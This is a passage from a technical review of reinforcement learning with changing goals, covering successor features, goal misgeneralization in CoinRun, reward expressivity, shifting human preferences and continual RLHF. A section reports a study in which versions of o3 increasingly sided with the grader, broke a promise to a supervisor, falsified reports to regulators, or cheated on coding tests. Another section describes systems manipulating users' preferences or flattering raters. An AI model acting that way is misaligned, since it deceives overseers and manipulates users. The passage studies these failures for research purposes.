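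Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound on dynamic regret with one part for prediction error and one for policy error. As the agent trains longer between observations, the prediction part stays the same or rises, while the policy part stays the same or falls. The best training time minimizes their sum. If the world never changes, the agent should train for as long as possible.

The experiments used simulated robots whose reward for moving forward varied like a wave, so the desired direction kept reversing. Of five training times, the second longest, with 152 updates between episodes, came close to the best result. Shorter and longer times gave less reward. The agent, which forecasts the next reward function, also beat a similar agent without forecasts in 19 of 21 comparisons, sometimes only slightly.

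The agent's forecasts depended on a slightly noisy measurement, received at the end of each episode, of the quantity that controlled the reward. This measurement would not be available if the goal were hidden. In a home, the robot might have to infer the quantity from a few rewards, and an owner's next request is much harder to forecast than a wave.

### Separating outcomes from their worth

An agent could adapt faster if a new goal did not require it to relearn what its actions lead to. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this possible by describing each step with a list of features $\phi$ and writing the reward as a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of the features it can expect:

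$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\phi_{t+i+1}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. In the corridor, the first feature is 1 when the robot enters the shelf cell, and the second is 1 when it enters the dock cell. Each feature is 0 otherwise, and an episode ends when the robot enters either cell. From cell 2, the robot can reach the shelf in three steps or the dock in one.

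| Policy | Successor features (shelf, dock) | Value if $w$ = (1, 0) | Value if $w$ = (0, 1) | Value if $w$ = (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always left | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

When the owner moves the reward from the shelf to the dock, only the weights change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The robot can immediately recalculate the value of both policies and switch to walking left. It can also handle a new mixture of the two goals, such as (1, 0.9), without more practice.

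The agent generally calculates each action's value under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) describes this as a way to reuse old policies on new tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) explains that, if the values are exact, choosing the best action according to an old policy's values gives a new policy at least as good as the old one.

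A policy that is at least as good as the stored ones may still be useless. If the robot has stored only the policy "always right" and the reward moves to the dock, it can find the dock from cell 2, where one step left enters it. From cell 3, both actions have a value of zero, because after either one the old policy would walk to the shelf. From the new weights, the robot can tell that the old policy is worthless but not what to do instead, so it has to learn successor features for a new policy. The features must also be able to express the new goal. For example, no weights on these two features could reward the robot for waiting in cell 3.

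Successor features could also help with outdated replay records. After the reward moves, a record of a step from cell 4 to cell 5 still shows correctly where that step leads, so it can still be used to train $\psi$. Only $w$ has to be estimated from recent rewards. An agent with a hidden goal can do this by comparing predicted and actual rewards, though the robot still has to try the dock to discover a reward there.

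### Fast and slow successor features

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) combines successor features with a chain of up to nine copies of the weights that compute them. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. After each update, neighboring copies move toward each other, and copies further along the chain change more slowly.

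Suppose a weight is 1 in every copy and a run of unusual experience moves it to 0 in the first. If the first copy then moves a tenth of the way toward its neighbor, its weight rises to 0.1. The agent needs no signal to start this process, which lets a brief disturbance fade but allows a lasting change to gradually move the whole chain.

In the main tests, simulated bodies had to walk or run forward while their mass changed every ten episodes. The reward rule stayed the same, so these tests do not measure how well the method handles a new goal. Agents that protected old weights did better than agents that reset some weights to stay plastic. The chain of successor features did best when the changes in mass were moderate or severe, but applying the chain to ordinary value estimates worked better when the changes were mild. Six or nine copies worked better than three.

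A smaller test did include a change in reward. An agent in a four-room maze earned 1 for reaching a green box and lost 1 for reaching a yellow one, and then the rewards were reversed. The agent went through this sequence twice. The chain of successor features again did best. But the slipperiness of the floor also varied, so the test does not separate the response to new rewards from the response to changing dynamics. Chua and colleagues averaged only five runs and did not measure plasticity directly.

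### Noise or a new goal?

An agent that receives an unexpected reward has to decide whether it was an accident or a sign of a new goal. Cossu and colleagues distinguish sporadic anomalies from lasting changes, but the first surprising reward can look the same in both cases.

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor fails to register 5% of successful deliveries, and the owner has a 1% chance of changing the goal before each episode. If the robot has just been sure of the shelf and now receives nothing there, the probability that the goal has changed is

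$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05} \approx 0.17$$

The sensor is the more likely explanation. A second zero in a row raises the probability of a new goal to about 0.81, and a third raises it to 0.99, assuming the owner does not change the goal back.

The robot may react too soon and leave a goal that still applies, or wait too long and keep pursuing one that its owner has dropped. The table shows the average number of trips to the wrong end for each period between goal changes, for a robot that switches ends after a fixed number of zeros in a row.

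| Zeros before switching | Goal changes every 100 episodes | Goal changes every 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 49 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Two zeros are the best threshold when the goal changes every 100 episodes, and three when it changes every 1,000. A robot therefore needs an estimate of how often its goal changes before it can interpret an unexpected zero. The best threshold also depends on the harm a mistake could cause. If deliveries to an abandoned shelf could injure someone, the robot should stop after the first zero, even though a sensor fault is more likely than a goal change.

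The table is for a robot that remembers both routes, so a false alarm wastes only a few trips. Suppose each false alarm also made the robot forget the way to the shelf, and relearning it took 50 trips. If the goal changed every 100 episodes, this would add about 10 wasted trips per period at a threshold of two zeros, and about 0.6 at a threshold of three. A robot that forgets would therefore have to wait for more evidence before switching, so it would respond more slowly to every real change of goal.

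## A reward that fits two goals in CoinRun

An agent can keep every skill it has learned and still pursue the wrong goal, even if its reward function never changes. This can happen when two goals earn the same rewards throughout training. The agent may learn either one, and its scores don't show which until the environment changes.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. They later renamed the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and "goal misgeneralization" became the usual term. The term describes an agent that earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. They use "goal" to mean a description that helps predict what the agent does, so the network need not represent it explicitly.

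### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well agents handle new levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

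Koch and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Since the coin was always at the end of the level, the rewards fitted both "get the coin" and "reach the end". They then put the coin in random reachable places in new levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident.

An agent can get a respectable score by reaching the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right, without using any information from the screen, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin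 lay in plain view behind it.

"Reach the end" is an approximate description of the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues ran the critic, which estimates future reward, on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases and kept going. So the policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

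In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. A different agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

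### How many unusual levels are enough?

When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent ran to the end without the coin only about a third as often. This failure became rarer still as the share rose toward 11%. The agent also died or got stuck more often, so its total score understates how much its goal improved.

The coin doesn't have to move far during training, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

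Including a few levels with a moved coin may not always be enough to teach an agent to go for the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If 1% of training levels have a moved coin and a perfect level scores 1, a policy that always runs right could average 0.99. A slightly clumsy policy that always goes for the coin and scores 0.97 on every level has a lower average, so ordinary training would favor the policy that runs right. More generally, a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal if the share of unusual levels is no larger than the shortfall in average score that training tolerates. The theorem proves that this is possible, but it doesn't prove that training will find such a policy.

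Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. The policy that always runs right has a regret of 1 on its worst levels, while the clumsy one has a regret of 0.03. They prove that a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot have this failure in any level from the same set. In grid mazes, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The remedy also works only if developers can generate the unusual levels and the reward is correct in them.

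Armstrong and colleagues instead had an agent look at 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards. Their algorithm proposed two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person chose between them, which supplied a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

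### Lost skill, wrong goal or changed reward?

An agent's score can fall because it has lost a skill, because its training never distinguished the intended goal from another one, or because the reward function has changed. These causes have different remedies, and a developer can tell them apart using recorded episodes, the original levels and a copy of the original reward function.

1. Score the recorded episodes again with the current reward function. If the same behavior in the same states now earns a different reward, the reward has changed.
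2. Run the agent on the original levels and score it with the original reward function. If it does worse than at the end of training, it has lost a skill.
3. Run it on levels where the possible goals require different behavior, and measure success at each goal separately.

| Cause | Recorded episodes | Original levels | Moved coin: gets the coin | Moved coin: reaches the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
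| Lost skill | Same reward | Worse than before | Rarely | Rarely |
| Skill that fails in new levels | Same reward | As good as before | Rarely | Rarely |
| Wrong goal | Same reward | As good as before | Mostly by accident | Usually |
| Changed reward | Different reward | As good as before | – | – |

The CoinRun agent fits the third row. The corridor robot fits the fourth when its owner moves the reward from the shelf to the dock. The causes can combine, so a developer should carry out all three steps even after finding a problem in the first. The recorded episodes must include the situations where the reward might have changed.

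The third step can detect only goals that somebody has thought of. A developer who measured only how often the agent reached the end would not have discovered that it would run through the wall. Koch and colleagues tried a more general test in a 20-by-20 grid. It estimates whether a path came from an agent heading for some cell or from a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had constructed these paths to imitate each kind of failure, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

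A badly written reward function is a separate problem. It can give the agent a high reward for behavior that nobody wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that it can occur together with goal misgeneralization.

Protection against forgetting does not correct a wrong goal. Replaying the original levels gives the CoinRun agent more practice at running right, and a penalty on weight changes would help preserve that habit. Greater skill can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of its environment. If the agent evaluates outcomes wrongly, a more accurate model lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

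### What a reward function can express

The CoinRun reward was correct, since the coin was the goal and only the coin earned a reward. For some tasks, no Markov reward function is correct. A Markov reward function, the usual kind, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks such a function can express. They considered three ways to state a task:

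- A set of acceptable policies. The reward function must give all of them the same return from the starting state, and every other policy less.
- A partial ranking of policies. Someone might call some policies great, some good and some unacceptable, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. This can express a preference for reaching a goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that, a halfway point within 20.

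For each of the three, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might visit two rooms in turn and have to switch on the heating in exactly one of them. Suppose it earns $a$ for "on" and $b$ for "off" in room 1, and $c$ for "on" and $d$ for "off" in room 2.

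| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | $a+\gamma d$ |
| Off | On | Yes | $b+\gamma c$ |
| On | On | No | $a+\gamma c$ |
| Off | Off | No | $b+\gamma d$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a+b+\gamma(c+d)$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are always equal, no choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

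The right action in room 2 depends on what the robot did in room 1, which the reward function cannot take into account. If the state also recorded whether the first room was heated, the reward could be 1 for ending with one heated room. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also describes these limits as applying to rewards that use the same states as the environment. Abel and colleagues chose not to study rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

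Using several reward functions at once also helps. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several functions together can express any set of deterministic policies. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. For the heating task, one function could count heated rooms and another could count unheated rooms, with a required minimum of one for each.

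Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible tasks, meaning that no reward function matched them. The share of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Their positive results give reward designers an algorithm that, for a finite environment with known transitions, finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm solves a set of linear inequalities, one for each comparison between policies that the task requires. The rewards must be free to take any value, because a version of the problem that allows only a limited set of values is NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves it in general.

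The algorithm can also search for one reward function that works in several environments. But a task may have a correct reward function in each environment and still have none that works in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may be unable to write a correct reward function in advance. The pendulum agent had a different problem, since a correct reward function existed for each of its goals.

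### Following the user or the grader

Training language models with reinforcement learning creates an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun. A grader, usually an automated program, scores the models' answers. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, the goals "do what they want" and "do what the grader rewards" produce the same behavior.

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported an experiment that separated the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower and means using a particular trick to raise the score, such as editing the tests a program has to pass.

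The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented a claim about what the grader wants as fact. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been an unreliable test, because a model may disbelieve the claim or recognize the test.

One claim alone would still be ambiguous. If a model believed that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and started using them, it might have concluded that users wanted them too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ preferred a feature $f$ and another party $D$ preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. As the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains, they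 measured how often each copy's code had the feature, $R$, and calculated

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where the subscripts refer to the two copies. A positive value means that the model sided with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The three features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, there were 36 training runs per model. Højmark and colleagues carried out these runs on four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

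Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the idea that later versions simply learned the documents better. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

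| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest, and most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

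To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but in three of four tests the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two models it had trained separately, both of which had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

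The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents may have accidentally favored one party, though that would not easily explain a change between versions trained on the same documents. The researchers had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean little reward-seeking or a poor setup. More capable models might recognize that someone had planted the beliefs.

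A reward-seeking model could adapt quickly to a new goal, since learning what the grader now rewards may be enough to change its behavior. It would adapt just as quickly if the grader were changed by mistake. If its developers changed their minds about the goal but didn't update the grader, the model would have no reason to change its behavior.

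## Rewards from people whose preferences change

In CoinRun, the reward function stayed fixed and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. When people supply the rewards, what they reward can also change. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A reward model trained in January predicts the judgments people made at that time, which they may later revise. The language model can also influence people's judgments, because they read what it writes.

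*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. What she wants is clear both times, but the assistant can't satisfy both requests.

### A reward function that depends on the person

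A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set of "cognitive states" $\Theta$ to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything in the person that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The world and the person change together, with probabilities

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

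The agent's action $a_t$ affects $\theta_{t+1}$, so the agent can change the person. In a hidden-mode MDP, by contrast, the goal changes regardless of what the agent does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows every reward function and how the person changes, so it doesn't need to detect the change. The open question is which reward function should score each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

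| Action | Reward from natural Bob | Reward from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for five steps. The same behavior then gets very different totals.

| Preferences used for scoring | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's, at every step | 50 | −500 |
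| The conspiracy theorist's, at every step | −500 | 500 |
| Those Bob has at each step | 50 | 300 |

In the last row, "always show" gets a reward of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each of the other four. Its total over $h$ steps is $100h-200$, compared with $10h$ for doing nothing, so it is better whenever the system plans at least three steps ahead.

A second example has the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on rewards and transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

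### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table shows the best policy under each for Bob, Diana and a third person, Derek, whose example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. All three start in their natural states.

| Preferences that score each step | Name | Shows Bob conspiracies? | Nudges Diana? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
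|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Real-time reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, planning only one step ahead | Myopic reward | No | No | Yes |
| The person's at the end | Final reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person's at the start | Initial reward | No | No | Yes |
| Those of one version the designer chooses | Privileged reward | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Natural shifts reward | No | No | Yes |
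| The person's at that moment, with influence forbidden | Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Those of every version the person could become | ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Training a recommender system on clicks resembles optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such a system gains by making users easier to please. For a simple class of problems with a one-way change between two sets of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that influencing the user becomes optimal over a long enough period if it raises the average reward. Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive to change preferences for later reward, but it creates other bad incentives. For example, the system gains by showing a misleading headline because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust.

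If reward is based on Bob's **final preferences**, an agent can get more reward by influencing him even in a single step, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100. Ordinary RLHF is similar in that raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can win their approval with flattery or by leaving out inconvenient information.

**Initial or chosen preferences.** Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the reward model learns his preferences, the system keeps him one and draws him back if he changes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob will repeat the preference that the system has maintained. Acting on fixed preferences can also change people so that they no longer share them. The system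 makes Derek a poet because he wanted it at the start, and his later unhappiness doesn't count. Letting a designer choose the right version of a person only helps if the designer chooses well, and the chosen version may still have an ambition like Derek's.

**Preferences without the AI's influence.** Natural shifts reward lets people develop on their own but gives the AI no credit for helping them develop further, so the AI doesn't nudge Diana. Derek still becomes a poet, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Forbidding influence altogether also protects Derek, but it makes doing nothing the only optimal policy in most of the examples. It also rules out the kind of help that tutors and therapists give, which is useful largely because it changes people.

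**All preferences at once.** ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person scores it at least as high as doing nothing. It then rules out any accepted policy if another scores higher for some version and no lower for the rest. Each conspiracy theory lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so only inaction passes. ParetoUD still allows influence where all versions agree. In one example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, and ParetoUD lets the system raise his target from two units to three by making him more anxious about dehydration. Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether that is desirable.

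### Can the choice be avoided?

One could include the cognitive state in the ordinary state and write a single reward function that takes it as an input. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any of the notions if the state records the whole history and the agent receives its total score at the end, but someone still has to decide how to calculate that score.

For inaction to be better over 1,000 steps, natural Bob would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −89,900, not at −100. A defender of real-time reward might object that his score would be much lower than −100 if he hated the idea enough, but the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response. Adding the two men's scores also assumes that a point means the same to both.

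Carroll and colleagues argue that learning what Bob truly wants would take either an exact model of human error or a rater with full information and no biases, and they doubt that a single true preference always exists. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect reward model, but partial corrections could still help. If Bob likes conspiracy theories because he now believes false things, a system could score its actions by what he would want with correct beliefs. Doing so is also a choice about whose judgment counts, though it is easier to defend than most.

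A more practical answer is to ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Diana could sign up for nudges in advance, and Bob could refuse conspiracy theories. A DR-MDP can't directly express such wishes because its reward functions don't score changes in the person, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues list. Asking would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but it wouldn't settle Alice's, since she gave advance instructions and then withdrew them.

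Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence also needs a "do nothing" action for comparison. A recommender system has no such action because it must show something, and they concede that treating ordinary news as the default is somewhat arbitrary. Their examples are tiny and show only that each notion can fail, not how often it would. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

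### What to do with old rewards

The same choice arises with outdated rewards in an agent's memory. Suppose Alice's January reward model gives a salad 0.9 and a burger 0.2, and her June model gives them 0.4 and 0.8. The assistant has the same number of records of each meal from each period.

If the assistant keeps the old rewards and can't tell the periods apart, it learns the average reward for each meal, 0.65 for the salad and 0.5 for the burger, and keeps recommending the salad. This is a compromise like the one the pendulum agent settled on. If it relabels the old records with the June model, it recommends the burger. If it keeps both models and scores every meal with each, it can weight the two scores as instructed, and it recommends the salad whenever January's preferences get more than 36% of the weight.

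| Treatment of old rewards | What it preserves | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | The judgments people actually gave | Mixes incompatible standards unless records are labeled |
| Relabel them with the current model | Old experience, scored by the current standard | Erases the old standard and spreads the current model's errors |
| Rehearse old reward models | Both standards, applied to new behavior as well | Keeps old errors and withdrawn goals, and someone must set the weights |

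Because of the final-reward problem, relabeling can also reward the assistant for changing a person's preferences. If the assistant talked Alice out of her health concerns in March, the reward model from June may score those conversations highly. Training on the new labels would then reinforce the behavior that changed her mind.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tests something close to relabeling. Its agent learns a model of several small grid worlds. While training on a new one, it regularly uses the model to imagine acting from states in earlier ones under its current policy. It scores the results with its current reward and value estimates and imitates the best quarter. At the end of training, the agent could do all four tasks in all three runs with this method and in none of the three with plain replay. Correcting the scorer raised the agent's stability on its least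 stable task from 27%, 19% and 42% in the three runs to 95%, 100% and 67%. Nobody's preferences changed in these tests, so the results show that fresh scores can preserve skills, but not that they can update a goal.

An agent can also discard old rewards and keep only what it learned about the world. *Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that differ only in their rewards, using generative replay to rehearse how the environment works.

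### Rehearsing old reward models

*Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CORE3, a method for agents whose objectives change. A self-driving car might have to balance speed against fuel use, and later comfort against staying in its lane. During each task, the agent receives rewards only for the current objectives, but it must remain able to pursue all earlier ones, in whatever proportions a user asks for.

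CORE3 empties its replay buffer when the task changes. It keeps a reward model with a separate output for each objective, and uses the outputs for old objectives to fill in the rewards missing from new experience. The agent therefore keeps practicing old objectives in the situations it now encounters.

The method depends on accurate predictions. If no predicted reward is wrong by more than $\delta$, the predicted return of any policy is wrong by at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate its chosen policy by that amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it loses at most

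$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to 100. However, $\delta$ is the largest error in any state, including states the agent never visited while learning the old objective. The old outputs also depend on shared layers that keep changing, although Li and colleagues report that this didn't make the predictions less accurate in practice.

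The experiments tested CORE3 on sequences of five tasks with two objectives each. The table gives the hypervolume relative to fine-tuning without rehearsal. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied the agent's available trade-offs are.

| Environment | EWC | CLEAR | CORE3 | CORE3 with true old rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid world | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
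| Ant robot | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Hopping robot | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

CORE3 came close to the version with true rewards, so its reward model was good enough for most of these tasks. Li and colleagues write that it beat the best alternative, CLEAR, by 171%, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage improvements over fine-tuning. CORE3's average of 3.93 is 77% higher than CLEAR's 2.22, or about 10% higher if the hopping robot is excluded.

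The simulator supplied the rewards in these tests, and the old objectives disappeared because their signals were missing, as if a sensor had failed, not because anyone had rejected them. *Preference-based Multi-Objective* (2025) learns a reward model with several objectives from users' preference data. Such a model could supply the separate outputs when the rewards come from people.

### Learning from successive sets of preferences

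In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on two sets of human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, one after the other. The first set covered posts about relationships, and the second covered 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking. The model had no access to the first set while it learned from the second.

CPPO modifies PPO by giving each sampled answer $x$ two weights, $\alpha$ for learning and $\beta$ for retention. Apart from a term that trains the critic, it maximizes

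$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(x)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(x)-\beta(x)\left(\log\pi_{\text{new}}(x)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

The weights depend on how likely the answer was and how well it scored.

| Answer | Learning weight $\alpha$ | Retention weight $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Raised | Raised |
| Likely, low reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, high reward | Raised | Lowered |
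| Unlikely, low reward | Lowered | Lowered |
| Anything in between | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The model thus keeps good behavior and can more easily change bad behavior. A larger reward model, trained on all the preferences, scored the final summaries. Forgetting is the drop in this score on relationship posts, so a negative value means the score improved.

| Method | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
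| PPO | 2.61 | 0.080 |
| PPO, retrained on both sets | 2.67 | 0.061 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.80 | 0.040 |
| CPPO | 3.21 | −0.161 |
| Summaries written by people | 2.90 | – |

CPPO's lead over PPO was 0.55 after the first set of preferences and 0.60 at the end, so most of it came from better learning in general. The scorer is also imperfect, as it rated CPPO's summaries above those written by people, while human judges preferred the human summaries. The judges rated summaries of 100 posts, with larger versions of the models, and gave the human summaries 4.90, CPPO's 4.73 and PPO's 4.37.

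The two sets of preferences mostly agreed. After the reward model learned the second set without protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the first fell only from 74.4% to 69.7%. CPPO relies on such agreement because its derivation assumes that the new reward model scores old prompts about as the previous one did, which is no longer true when people change their minds about those prompts.

Much of the same group then developed COPR (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, *COPR*, 2025) and tested it on three more varied tasks: helpful and harmless answers to questions, Reddit summaries, and positive endings for movie reviews. COPR needs no separate reward model. It uses people's ranking of several answers to a prompt to calculate a target for how probability should be divided among them. To get the target, it multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{A(y)/\beta}$, as in reinforcement learning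 with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. $A(y)$ rises evenly with an answer's rank and stays within fixed limits. If two answers start out equally likely, with $A = 0.5$ for the preferred one, −0.5 for the other and $\beta = 1$, the target is 73% to 27%. COPR stores these targets for a sample of old prompts. If later training moves the model away from them, the penalty for doing so grows.

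The table gives results for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. DPO, or direct preference optimization, also trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | Average score after three tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with 5% of old data replayed | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| COPR with plain replay instead of stored targets | 0.752 | −0.025 |
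| COPR without protection for old tasks | 0.712 | −0.056 |
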